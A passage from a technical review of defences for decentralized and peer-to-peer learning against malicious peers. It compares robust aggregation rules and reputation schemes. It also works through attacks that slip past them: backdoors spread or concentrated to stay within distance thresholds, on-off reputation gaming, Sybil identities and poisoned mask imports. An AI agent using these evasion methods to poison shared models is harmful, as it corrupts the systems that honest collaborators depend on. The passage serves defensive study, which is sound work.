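| BALANCE | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
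| UBAR | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

When the liar sends 1.3, the median, trimmed mean and clipping do no better than the plain mean. The value looks like ordinary variation among honest agents, so it still biases the result slightly. UBAR excludes 1.3 because three honest values are closer to the receiver's own, and its loss test would also have rejected it.

When the unusual but honest peer sends 3.0, every robust rule leaves the receiver far below the honest mean of 1.44. Clipping at least lets that peer pull the receiver by 0.06 each round. UBAR would reject 3.0 even if the receiver knew that all its neighbours were honest, because that value has a high loss on the receiver's own data.

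No rule that uses only these five numbers can remove this problem, because the receiver sees the same numbers whether 3.0 comes from an honest peer or a lying one. The right answer is 1.44 if the peer is honest and 1.05 if it is lying, so any value a rule gives is wrong by at least 0.195 in one of the two cases. To do better, the receiver needs other evidence about the peer.

### What the guarantees assume

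Guarantees for the median, trimmed mean and Krum assume that malicious peers are a minority among the models being compared. Suppose the receiver is at 1.0, with one honest peer at 0.9 and three malicious peers that all send 10. The median is 10, the trimmed mean is 7, and Krum selects 10 because the three identical values are close to one another. Clipping gives 1.16, and BALANCE and UBAR both give 0.95. These three rules move the receiver less because they measure distance from its own model, which the malicious peers don't choose.

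UBAR still needs an estimate of how many neighbours are honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a receiver without this estimate should assume it has one honest neighbour, but it would then ignore most of what honest peers send. BALANCE and clipping work without the estimate. However, the proof for clipping requires a limit on the total weight of links to malicious peers, and it depends on how well the network connects the honest ones.

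Honest peers must also be reasonably similar. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted Krum and shows that its squared error is at most the variance of the honest models multiplied by

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

With five models, one of them dishonest, this factor is 8. The honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a variance of 0.0125, so Krum's result must lie within about 0.32 of their mean. If 3.0 replaces 1.2 among the honest values, the variance rises to 0.755 and the maximum distance from the mean rises to about 2.5, which is too large to be a useful limit.

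The proofs for BALANCE assume that all honest data come from the same distribution, and Guo and colleagues designed UBAR for that case too. The guarantee from He and colleagues allows the data to differ, but it leaves an error that grows with both the heterogeneity of the data and the weight of the malicious links.

Closeness to the honest average can also be the wrong goal. If agents combine gradients, which give the direction of the next training step, a small error can reverse the step. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious ones of −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way.

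### How a backdoor fits within a small distance

In a large model, an attacker can hide a harmful change by spreading it across many parameters. Suppose honest models typically differ from their average by 1 in each of 100 parameters, some upwards and some downwards. Each honest model is then a distance of 10 from the average. A malicious model that differs by 0.5 in every parameter, always in the direction the attacker wants, is only 5 from the average. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used this weakness to make Krum select malicious parameters.

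The coordinate-wise median has a similar problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weak assumptions about honest gradients, its worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 100 parameters to a million multiplies that error by 100.

An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few parameters. If a model has a million parameters, each about 0.02 in size, its parameter vector has length 20, and BALANCE's default threshold at the end of training is about 2.2. An attacker who starts from a copy of the receiver's model could change 10,000 parameters by 0.022 each, more than doubling them, and leave the other 99% unchanged. The distance would be 100 × 0.022 = 2.2, within the threshold. Whether this is enough for a backdoor depends on the model, but distance alone can't distinguish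 it from harmless training that moves the model equally far.

Krum has failed against this kind of attack in practice. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one of ten agents sent updates designed to cause a targeted error while preserving ordinary performance. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The shared model made the targeted error and still performed well on other inputs.

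### Early tests with similar data

In Guo and colleagues' original tests, 30 honest agents learned to classify images, and malicious agents made up 10, 30 or 50% of the network. UBAR was the only robust rule that produced accurate models in every test, including one where the attackers could see their neighbours' models. But all the honest agents drew their data from the same distribution, so a model that did well for one agent usually did well for the others.

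He and colleagues tested what happens when that is no longer true. They divided agents into two groups joined by a single link, with no attackers. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or UBAR, the first group's model reached only about 50% accuracy, because its agents had rejected what the other group had learned about the remaining digits. Clipping performed about as well as plain averaging, because it shortened the unusual contributions without discarding them.

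They also tried bucketing, in which a receiver randomly sorts incoming models into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Bucketing raised the trimmed mean above 50%, still below clipping, and barely improved UBAR.

In further tests with different data, two attackers joined 9 or 10 honest agents in better-connected networks. Clipping did best against all four attacks.

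### Adaptive attacks and different data

Fang and colleagues compared more rules under stronger attacks. In their standard test, 20 clients learned to recognise handwritten digits, each client exchanged models with 10 others, and 4 of the 20 were malicious. About 80% of each client's data came from one digit. In a harder version, each client had examples of only three digits.

The adaptive attacker knew the honest models and BALANCE's rule, and made small changes to honest models to try to get past the rule. The backdoor attack was separate and came from earlier work. All figures except backdoor success are error rates for the worst-performing honest client.

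| Rule | No attack | Adaptive attack | Backdoor success | Three digits, no attack | Three digits, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 91% |
| Median | 14% | 66% | 1% | 56% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 87% | 72% | 17% | 81% |
| Krum | 10% | 14% | 1% | 46% | 46% |
| Clipping | 10% | 91% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| UBAR | 14% | 14% | 1% | 42% | 54% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 1% | 10% | 14% |

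In the standard test, a client that trained alone had an error rate of 29%. Clients using the median, trimmed mean or clipping had higher error rates under the adaptive attack, so they would have done better to train alone. The backdoor attack had a low success rate against the median, but this isn't reassuring because clients using the median had an error rate of 66% under that attack.

When each client had data for three digits, Krum and UBAR did badly even without an attacker. Krum adopts a single neighbour's model, which may classify most digits poorly, and UBAR selects models that do well on the receiver's own three. BALANCE did no worse than plain averaging, because it doesn't have to reject a fixed number of neighbours and can accept them all if their models are close enough.

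The results for clipping contradict those of He and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups tested different rules. Fang and colleagues describe clipping as limiting the length of each received model to the length of the receiver's own, whereas He and colleagues limit the size of the difference between the two models. If a liar in the scalar example sent −10, limiting its length would turn this into −1.0 and bring the average down to 0.58, while clipping the difference at 0.3 would give an average of 0.98. If the experiments by Fang and colleagues limited the length of the received model, their results are weak evidence about clipping the difference.

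BALANCE's results are strong, but its own designers ran the tests, and they used small models. The adaptive attack tried to raise the error rate, so it doesn't show how well BALANCE would defend against a backdoor built to stay just inside the method's threshold.

UBAR did much better in Rangwala and colleagues' 2025 MURMURA experiments, where it clearly beat plain averaging among honest wearable devices with different data. A likely reason is that each device needed a model for its own user, while Fang and colleagues' clients had to recognise digits that only their neighbours had seen. Rejecting dissimilar peers helps an agent specialise but prevents it from learning what only those peers know. In 2026, Vaishnav and colleagues compared Krum, BALANCE and UBAR with their own system, DMTT.

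### When distance means little

These rules assume that similar parameters have similar effects, which isn't always true of adapters and masks. If a peer doubles every number in one of a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices and halves every number in the other, the adapter behaves exactly as before, but its stored numbers are very different. A receiver should therefore multiply the two matrices together before it measures a distance or takes a median.

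Masks for different tasks can be far apart even if every peer is honest, so a distance threshold would be a poor filter for MOSAIC. Capping the size of each imported score would make more sense. In the earlier example, a score of +2 with a weight of 0.1 switched on a connection that the agent had scored at −0.2. If the agent capped imported scores at 0.5, the sum would be 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.07, and the connection would stay off. An attacker could still change connections that the agent scores close to zero.

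### Choosing a threshold

In theory, the clipping radius should depend on how far the receiver is from its honest neighbours:

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight of its malicious neighbours. With the values in the scalar example, this gives about 0.24. With no malicious neighbours, the radius becomes infinite and clipping turns into plain averaging.

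Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object that a receiver can calculate this radius only if it already knows which neighbours are honest. In practice, He and colleagues used a substitute based on the distances to the closest neighbours, and found that small changes in the radius made little difference. Gaucher and colleagues consider the method very sensitive to the radius and point out that the theory doesn't cover the substitute. They offer clipping rules that a receiver can compute, but their proofs cover only averaging fixed values, without training between rounds.

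An operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold by experiment.

1. Train a set of peers known to be honest, with realistic differences in their data. At several stages, record the distance between each pair of neighbours relative to the length of the receiver's parameters.
2. Start with a threshold that would accept about 95% of these honest contributions at each stage.
3. Without attackers, compare the agents' performance with plain averaging and with the local-only baseline.
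4. Build poisoned contributions that lie just inside the threshold, including a backdoor, and measure the harm.
5. If the harm is too great, lower the threshold and repeat the third and fourth steps.

If no threshold gives acceptable results in both comparisons, distance is the wrong check for that collective. The operator should also avoid recalculating the threshold automatically from live contributions, since attackers could raise it by sending slightly more distant models each round.

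Fang and colleagues found that BALANCE's error rose when $\gamma$ or $\kappa$ was too large. A large $\gamma$ lets malicious models in, while a large $\kappa$ shrinks the threshold so fast that the receiver rejects honest ones. How fast the threshold shrinks matters less than its starting value. When the threshold never shrank, the highest error under the attacks in their standard test was 14%, compared with 11% for BALANCE.

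A larger weight $\alpha$ on the receiver's own model also limits the damage. With the trimmed mean under one strong attack, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the error from 80% to 43%. With BALANCE under a weak attack, however, the same change increased the error from 5% to 10%, because the receiver learned less from its honest neighbours.

After deployment, some symptoms suggest that the threshold is wrong.

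| Symptom | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The receiver rejects or shortens most contributions and performs no better than it would alone | Too tight |
| The receiver does badly on inputs that only the rejected peers have seen | Too tight |
| Models work well within each group of peers, but the average of all the models works badly | Too tight between groups |
| Performance drops soon after imports | Too loose |
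| Parameters keep drifting in a direction that local training opposes | Too loose |
| Neighbours agree closely, but the receiver's loss stays high | Too loose, possibly with colluding peers |

He and colleagues saw the split between groups even when both had the same kind of data. With the trimmed mean, averaging the models within each group gave a model that was over 80% accurate, but averaging the models across both groups gave one that was less than 30% accurate.

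If several malicious neighbours send similar updates, each update looks normal when the receiver compares it with the others. Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore treat low variation among trusted neighbours as suspicious when the receiver's own loss remains high.

A backdoor that stays within the threshold may produce none of these symptoms, so the operator can measure that risk only by planting a backdoor in a test.

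## Judging the contributor and removing what it supplied

Node validation judges a peer on its whole record. A receiver that tests each contribution separately ignores that record, so if a peer has sent three poisoned masks, its fourth mask gets the same test as one from a peer that has never sent a poisoned mask.

Keeping a record of alarms about each peer can make up for a weak detector. In the earlier example, the detector's alarms were correct only 32% of the time when 1% of adapters were poisoned. If 1% of peers are hostile and poison everything they send, a second alarm about the same peer raises the chance that it is hostile from 32% to 96%. This assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but they may not be, because an honest peer with an unusual task could set off the same detector every time.

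### From evidence to a score

1. The receiver collects evidence. For each contribution it records the sender, the hash of the files, the test and the result.
2. It turns the evidence into a score.
3. It decides whether to share the score with other agents.
4. It acts on the score, for example by giving the peer less weight.
5. It lets the peer appeal, and it sets a date on which the verdict expires.

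A peer should be judged on evidence of dishonesty rather than on how useful its mask is, since an honest peer's mask can fail on the receiver's task. Signs of a backdoor are better evidence against the peer than poor performance, and two conflicting messages signed by the peer are better still.

A common way to compute the score is the Beta reputation formula, which divides the good evidence by all the evidence and gradually forgets both. After each test the receiver updates two totals:

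$$G \leftarrow \lambda G + g, \qquad B \leftarrow \lambda B + b, \qquad R = \frac{G}{G+B}.$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the contribution passed and 0 if it failed, $b$ is the reverse, and $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor. With $\lambda$ = 0.9, a result loses half its weight in about seven rounds. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain a success rate is after a given number of successes and failures. The full version adds 1 to each total before dividing, so a peer with no record scores 0.5.

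### The on-off attack

A peer that has passed 20 tests in a row has a $G$ of about 8.8 and a score of 1. If its next contribution fails, $G$ falls to 7.9, $B$ becomes 1, and the score is 7.9 / 8.9 ≈ 0.89. (The full version gives 0.82.) A receiver that accepts any peer with a score of at least 0.7 would keep accepting this peer until its fourth failure in a row.

An attacker can exploit this by alternating between good and bad behaviour, called an on-off attack. With the same settings, the score of a peer that poisons every fourth contribution never drops below about 0.71, so the peer can continue indefinitely. Removing the forgetting factor makes the problem worse, because after 1,000 good rounds the attacker could fail 428 tests in a row before its score dropped below 0.7.

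The receiver can give failures more weight. If each failure counts as 10, a single one lowers the score from 1 to 0.44, and the peer must pass nine more tests to get back above the 0.7 threshold. With a 2% false-alarm rate, even an honest peer would be below the threshold for about a sixth of its contributions.

A contribution that fails the receiver's test does no harm, because the receiver rejects it. Scoring peers on their test results is still useful, because a peer's failures give the receiver reason to suspect other contributions from that peer that its tests may have missed. But a poisoned contribution that passes counts in the peer's favor, so an attacker whose backdoors always pass will have a perfect score.

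### Acting on a verdict

The mildest response to a low score is to reduce the peer's weight. The receiver can also quarantine the peer, continuing to test its contributions without importing them, or stop accepting them altogether.

Quarantine takes computing time, but it lets an honest peer regain trust. A peer that can't send anything can't produce new evidence, and the forgetting factor won't help it, because $G$ and $B$ shrink by the same factor and the score stays the same. If the receiver doesn't want to spend that time on quarantine, it should set a date to give the peer a new trial.

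If a peer appeals, another agent can rerun the stored contribution through a different test. This is most useful for peers with unusual tasks, because they may repeatedly fail the original test for harmless reasons. Verdicts based on a detector's alarms should expire, but a verdict based on two conflicting signed messages should stand until the peer's operator has found out what happened, since an intruder may have been using the peer's key.

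### Private and shared verdicts

Suppose each of 100 agents has 10 neighbours. If every agent tests all its neighbours, the collective runs 1,000 evaluations per round. Testing each agent once and sharing the result would reduce this to 100.

When agents reuse one another's ratings of peers, liars can rate honest peers too low and each other too high. Suppose three agents rate an honest peer at 0.9 and two liars rate it at 0. The average is 0.54, so a receiver that requires an average of at least 0.7 would drop the peer.

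A collective can reduce the risk by randomly assigning several evaluators to each peer and following the majority. In the table, a fifth of the agents are assumed to be hostile.

| Evaluators per peer | Evaluations per round | Chance that liars decide a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 3 | 300 | About 10% |
| 5 | 500 | About 6% |
| All 10 neighbours, each for itself | 1,000 | None |

Even an honest evaluator can only report on what the peer sent it. A Byzantine peer can send a clean mask to the evaluators and a poisoned one to everyone else. If peers are supposed to send the same mask to all receivers, the evaluators can publish its hash, and each receiver can check that its copy matches. A receiver whose copy matches can safely reuse the verdict, but the peer's next mask needs a new test.

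### Learning whom to trust from neighbours' opinions

An agent may need to judge a peer that it never hears from directly. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for doing this that works even when most agents lie, provided that honest agents have some direct evidence.

Each message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$ comes with a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$, a noisy number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up how far these observations lie above or below one half:

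$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac12\right).$$

If the total is zero or more, the agent trusts $j$ and sets its opinion of $j$ to 1. Otherwise, it sets that opinion to 0. It doesn't use other agents' opinions here, so false accusations can't affect its trust in a peer it observes directly. For a peer it doesn't observe, the agent averages its own previous opinion and the latest opinions of the neighbours it trusts. It trusts the peer if the average is at least 1/2.

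For example, suppose A hears from an honest agent B and a liar L. A wants to judge M, a hostile agent that only B observes. B's opinion of M is 0, L says 1, and A's own opinion starts at 1. As long as A trusts L, its opinion of M falls from 1 to 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52, then settles at 0.5, which still counts as trust. Once A's own observations expose L, A averages only B's opinion and its own. Its opinion of M then halves in every round, so A stops trusting M almost immediately.

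Akgün and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, every honest agent eventually judges all the others correctly. They also proved that the average error goes to zero. The proofs have four conditions:

- Honest agents can pass information to one another, directly or through other honest agents.
- At least one honest agent observes each hostile agent.
- Observations average above 1/2 for honest agents and below 1/2 for hostile ones, and these averages don't change over time.
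- Observations of the same agent are independent of one another.

In their simulations, the hostile agents knew who was honest and always reported the opposite, calling honest agents hostile and each other honest. There were 40 honest and 60 hostile agents, and the observations averaged 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for hostile ones. With links placed at random, the honest agents stopped making mistakes after 58 rounds on average. When the honest agents formed a ring, this took 113 rounds because information had further to travel. The honest agents eventually stopped making mistakes in all 500 trials of each kind.

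The second condition is essential. In a small example, two honest agents observed only one of two hostile agents. Before they recognized that agent as hostile, it vouched for the other. The honest agents never corrected their opinion of the unobserved agent, because neither had direct evidence about it. This failure occurred in all ten trials.

Getting suitable observations is the hardest part for a collective that shares parameters. Robots can get them from the physical properties of radio signals, which may reveal that several supposed senders are one transmitter. An agent that imports masks would have to use its own tests. If a mask with a backdoor passes those tests as often as an honest mask does, the average for the hostile peer won't be below 1/2, and the guarantee no longer applies.

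### Peers that attack only some of the time

An on-off attacker can also break the third condition. Suppose observations average 0.65 for honest messages and 0.25 for malicious ones. An agent that attacks in a fifth of its messages averages 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.57. This is above 1/2, so its neighbours trust it more firmly as they collect more evidence.

Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between neighbours. Each agent finds the neighbour with the highest total and trusts every neighbour whose total is within $\xi n^{\gamma}$ of it, where $n$ is the number of observations so far, $\xi$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1.

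The exponent matters because random differences between two honest neighbours grow roughly with the square root of $n$, while the gap between an honest neighbour and an attacker grows in proportion to $n$. An allowance that grows at a rate between these two will eventually distinguish attackers from honest neighbours. The table uses the settings from the paper's simulations, $\xi$ = 0.15 and $\gamma$ = 0.7, and honest observations spread evenly between 0.3 and 1. The attacker from the example has an average of 0.57.

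| Observations | Typical random difference between honest neighbours | Allowance | Expected gap to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 19 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 95 | 800 |

After 100 observations, the allowance is only slightly larger than the typical random difference, so an agent will still exclude some honest neighbours. After 10,000 observations, the agent is very unlikely to make either kind of mistake.

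Aydın and colleagues proved that the probability of misjudging a neighbour falls towards zero and that the mistakes stop after some finite time. Honest agents then agree on a value, although attackers' early influence can push it outside the range of the agents' starting values. Waiting longer before the first exchange reduces this influence. In simulations with 10 honest and 15 hostile agents, the honest agents observed their neighbours for 60 rounds before they began averaging. They reached agreement in every trial, but ended up further from the correct value when attackers revealed themselves in 20% of messages than in 80%.

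The proof covers attacks that occur at random or at regular intervals. Aydın and colleagues leave attackers that time their attacks strategically to future work, so the method doesn't guarantee protection against a peer that behaves well for months and then attacks once.

It also assumes that observations of all honest neighbours have the same average. If an honest peer averages 0.57 because its task is unusual, its total will look exactly like the attacker's. Its neighbours will eventually exclude it, and this mistake becomes more certain as they gather more evidence.

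### SwarmShield

SwarmShield combines a reputation score with shared verdicts. Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, describe it as a defence for nodes that train one model together without a permanent central server. In each round:

1. Each node trains on its own data and publishes a hash of selected layers of its model to a shared log that nobody can alter.
2. The nodes elect a leader, voting on the basis of past trust scores. No node can vote for itself.
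3. The leader checks the hashes, compresses the parameters to a few numbers per node, and groups similar nodes into clusters.
4. It updates every node's trust score according to the node's distance from the centre of the main cluster.
5. It leaves out nodes with low scores and averages the rest, weighted by score. A node that falls below the threshold gets a cool-down period in which to improve, and it can rejoin later.

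If $d_i$ is node $i$'s distance from the centre and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance of any node, the new score is

$$T_i(t) = (1-\alpha)\,T_i(t-1) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{d_{\max}}\right) - \lambda\kappa_i,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how fast old behaviour fades, $\kappa_i$ is 1 if the hash didn't match, and $\lambda$ here sets the penalty for a mismatch. The threshold is the average score minus a chosen number of standard deviations.

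Both rules have side effects. The most distant node always gets zero for the round, even when all the nodes are honest and almost identical. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, a score of 0.9 would fall to 0.63. In a group of three, no score can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations below the average, so a threshold set lower than that would never exclude a node.

The main tests used three nodes, one of which poisoned its own training data. The figures are accuracies on ordinary photographs and on heart recordings (ECGs). FGSM and PGD are standard ways of making small, harmful changes to inputs.

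| Attack | Photos, undefended | Photos, SwarmShield | ECGs, undefended | ECGs, SwarmShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 58% | 99% | 99% |
| Swapped labels | 59% | 71% | 41% | 2% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 71% | 91% | 100% |
| FGSM | 57% | 71% | 87% | 98% |
| PGD | 58% | 71% | 93% | 50% |

Justine and colleagues report the photo results as an average improvement of 24.8%, but they are hard to interpret. The attacks barely affected the undefended system, so there was little damage to repair. With SwarmShield, the nodes also did 13 points better under attack than with no attacker. Excluding a bad node can't explain that, and the paper contains no explanation. On a third dataset, of skin images, SwarmShield changed accuracy by less than one point in every case.

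The ECG results show how the score can fail. A model that is wrong 98% of the time on a two-class task has learned the labels almost exactly in reverse, so the defence seems to have favoured the attacker. Justine and colleagues explain that swapping the labels left the recordings unchanged, so the resulting updates looked normal.

In a test with ten nodes, three of them malicious, SwarmShield gave smaller but more plausible gains, raising accuracy by 2 to 3 points over plain averaging under each of three attacks. When Justine and colleagues removed the clustering step, accuracy under PGD fell to 67%, below the 76% for plain averaging, because the trust model then learned what was normal from poisoned updates as well as honest ones. In another test, with swapped labels, accuracy fell from 82% when 30% of nodes were malicious to 2% when half were.

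None of these attacks planted a backdoor or adapted to the defence. No malicious node became leader either, although the leader calculates every node's scores and could falsify them.

### VALID: an alarm without a culprit

A group of agents may be able to prove that someone lied without being able to tell who. *VALID* uses this limited kind of detection. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024) argue that attacks are rare and that robust aggregation rules make learning worse when there is no attack. Their agents therefore train with ordinary averaging and check afterwards whether everyone followed the protocol.

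During training, each agent sends its neighbours its model and gradient. At the end, the agents compare hashes of all the messages. An honest agent must have sent the same message to all its neighbours, and each of its models must follow from the messages it received and the gradient it reported. If B claims to have sent A the value 4, but A claims to have received 3, everyone can see the contradiction, but nobody can tell which of them is lying unless the messages are signed.

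The agents also check the final gradients. At the best common model, each agent's gradient still points in its own direction, but the gradients cancel out. The agents agree in advance on a limit for the average squared size of these gradients, which reflects how much their data can reasonably differ.

Suppose three agents have pulls of 2, −1 and −1. The pulls sum to zero, and their average square is 2, below the alarm limit of 3. If the third agent lies to move the others to a model where their pulls are 3 and 1, it must report −4 to keep the sum at zero. That raises the average square to 8.7 and triggers the alarm. A smaller lie would go undetected, such as moving the others to a model where their pulls are 2.2 and −0.8. The third agent would then report −1.4, and the average square would be only 2.5.

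Bakshi and colleagues proved that each honest agent either raises the alarm or ends up with a model that honest agents with permissible data could have produced. They also proved that no method of this kind can do better, since a liar can always imitate an honest agent with unusual data. The proofs require that the honest agents stay connected to each other when the liars are removed, and that the loss function has a single minimum, which the loss functions of most neural networks do not.

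The researchers tested VALID on 20 agents that learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of them rotated. Without an attacker, VALID did better than UBAR and a median rule. When one agent added random noise to its model, VALID's accuracy fell as the noise increased, while the accuracy of the other two methods stayed steady. VALID could detect the attack, and its sensitivity depended on a setting that the researchers chose by experiment to avoid false alarms.

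After an alarm, the agents can train again with a robust rule, or stop and look for the attacker. Either way they lose the training run. An attacker who only wants to cause delay could set off the alarm every time, so VALID suits collectives that can find and remove an attacker. It also requires all the agents to aim for the same model, so it would not work for a collective like MOSAIC.

### Sybil identities

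Judging a peer assumes that it can't come back under another name. An attacker who creates many names also gains influence immediately. In MOSAIC, an agent with a return of 0.2 gives its imports a total starting weight of 0.4. If it imports from three honest peers and one attacker, each gets 0.1. If the attacker uses nine identities, each of the twelve imports gets about 0.033, so the rule from Nath and colleagues gives the attacker 0.3 in total and the three honest peers 0.1 between them.

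FoolsGold (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) sums each client's updates over all past rounds, compares the totals by cosine similarity, and gives less weight to clients whose totals are very similar. The idea is that Sybil identities, which share a goal, send more similar updates than honest clients, whose data differ.

Comparing each identity's total update across rounds can expose Sybils that swap roles between rounds. Suppose two Sybil identities want to move the model in the direction (1, 0). In one round they send (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a similarity of −0.8 and look unrelated. If they swap roles in the next round, both totals are (2, 0), and their similarity is 1. However, an attacker who knows the totals are compared can keep the roles fixed. The similarity of the totals then stays at −0.8, and the average of the two updates is still (1, 0).

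FoolsGold can also down-weight honest peers whose contributions are similar. MOSAIC agents deliberately import from peers with similar tasks, and those peers may well train similar masks. A lone attacker with an unusual goal keeps its full weight because its contribution resembles no one else's. Justine and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to its settings.

The collective can also make identities harder to obtain by requiring an operator's approval, a deposit, or a computational puzzle like those in TorMentor for each one. In the MOSAIC example, an attacker with nine identities must meet the requirement nine times to get three times the weight of an attacker with one. This discourages attackers from creating many identities, but it also keeps out honest peers with little money or computing power.

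Probation is less of a burden on honest peers, but an attacker may get through it with little effort. If a new peer gets no weight until 20 of its contributions have passed their tests, an attacker with nine identities needs 180 passes. It could get them by resending masks from honest peers, so the receiver should not count copies toward the 20.

A limit on the combined weight of all newcomers works better. If newcomers on probation share a total weight of 0.05, an attacker gains little by adding more of them. A newcomer should also never score higher than a peer that the collective has caught cheating. Under the full Beta formula a newcomer starts at 0.5, so a cheat with a score of 0.3 could raise it by rejoining under a new name.

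### When the verdict comes late

A receiver may discover that a peer is hostile long after importing from it. Excluding the peer prevents further harm but leaves the earlier imports in place. To find them, the receiver needs a provenance log that records the sender, hash, time and weight of each import, and the name of the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's parameters) from before it. The log should also list every contribution the agent has sent since that import.

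That last entry matters because the poison may have spread to other agents. If each agent passed its mask to three others, and this happened three times in succession, up to 39 more agents may need a warning.

Rollback means restoring a checkpoint saved before the poisoned import. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint every 25 iterations, imports a poisoned mask at iteration 210 and discovers the poisoning at iteration 260. It goes back to iteration 200, losing 60 iterations of work, and can then retrain with the imports it still trusts. This reliably removes the poison if the checkpoint is clean, which is doubtful if the peer was hostile earlier than anyone realised. An agent should therefore also keep some much older checkpoints.

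In gossip averaging, one agent can't remove a poisoned contribution by rolling back alone. Suppose a liar shifts one of ten honest agents by 1, once, and the ten then average equally with one another. All ten are now off by 0.1. If only the first agent rolls back to its clean value, the next round of averaging leaves everyone off by 0.09. The agents have to stop exchanging parameters, roll back together, and only then start again.

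### Why a MOSAIC agent can't simply delete an import

An agent can easily remove an adapter it has kept as a separate file by no longer loading it. A MOSAIC agent also keeps its imported masks separate until the next batch arrives, so until then it can drop a mask and adjust the weights of the others. However, the agent's own scores may still contain adjustments it made while using the mask.

When the next batch arrives, the agent adds the weighted scores together and keeps only the sum. Nath and colleagues included this step to save memory, and it doesn't change the agent's behaviour at that moment, but afterwards the agent can no longer delete an import. Suppose that for one connection the agent's own score is 0.5, an honest import's is −0.8 and a poisoned import's is 2, with weights of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The merged score is 0.325 − 0.14 + 0.35 = 0.535. Countless other combinations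 give the same sum, so the agent can't work out from it how much the poisoned import contributed.

If the agent has stored the poisoned mask and its weight, it can subtract 0.35 and get 0.185. If it has merged again since then, with a weight of 0.8 on its own mask, it should subtract 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. This removes exactly what the poisoned mask added through merging, but it doesn't undo the training since the poisoned merge. If training had lowered the score by 0.3 to compensate for the poison, that reduction would remain after the subtraction, and the connection might switch off when it should be on.

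To keep this option, an agent must store every mask it imports, which comes to 80 masks over 200 iterations if it imports four every 10 iterations. It must store the scores, not just the bits, so each mask with 32-bit scores takes as much space as a backbone with 32-bit weights. The agent can keep the masks on disk, since it needs them only if a verdict arrives late. Saving its own mask before each merge would take a quarter of that space and would allow a rollback, but not a subtraction.

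### Unlearning

If an agent has neither a clean checkpoint nor a stored copy of the import, it can try unlearning, which changes the parameters to roughly what they would have been without the contribution. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch.

The evidence covered earlier gives little reason to rely on the less demanding methods. In the 2026 experiments by Zhan and colleagues and by Huo and colleagues, neither further training on clean examples nor a patch reliably disabled backdoors. None of these experiments removed a known contribution from a group of agents that had already passed it on.

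An agent that still has the poisoned import can search for the backdoor's trigger. It runs two copies of its model, with and without the import, on a wide range of inputs and looks for cases where only the copy with the import gives a harmful answer. If it finds the trigger, it can train on triggered inputs with the correct answers, which penalises the backdoor directly. If it doesn't, it falls back on ordinary training with clean data.

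Afterwards the agent should test with variations of the trigger that it didn't use in training, because backdoors often respond to a family of phrases. Even if the backdoor fails on all of 100 independent triggered inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That may be too high for an agent that handles passwords, and its operator should retrain it from a source known to be clean.

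## How much connectivity a network needs to withstand liars

An agent can trim or shorten bad contributions only if it receives enough good ones, which depends on the topology. The theory starts from a simplified collective in which each agent holds one number and repeatedly combines it with its neighbours' numbers. The goal is for the honest agents to reach the same value whatever the liars send. For this problem, a designer can use the pattern of links to calculate how many liars the network will withstand.

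### Robustness and local trimming

Each honest agent assumes that at most $F$ of its neighbours are malicious. It drops the $F$ largest of the values above its own and the $F$ smallest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than $F$ values on either side, it drops all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own, which this version of trimming always keeps.

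The risk is that a group of agents with similar values drops everything that arrives from outside the group. To prevent this, at least one member needs more outside neighbours than it can drop. The property called r-robustness makes this precise. A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has $r$ or more neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets with no members in common, at least one set is r-reachable. If $N_i$ stands for the neighbours of agent $i$, this means that

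$$\max\Big(\max_{i\in S_1}|N_i\setminus S_1|,\ \max_{i\in S_2}|N_i\setminus S_2|\Big)\ \ge\ r$$

for all such pairs $S_1$ and $S_2$.

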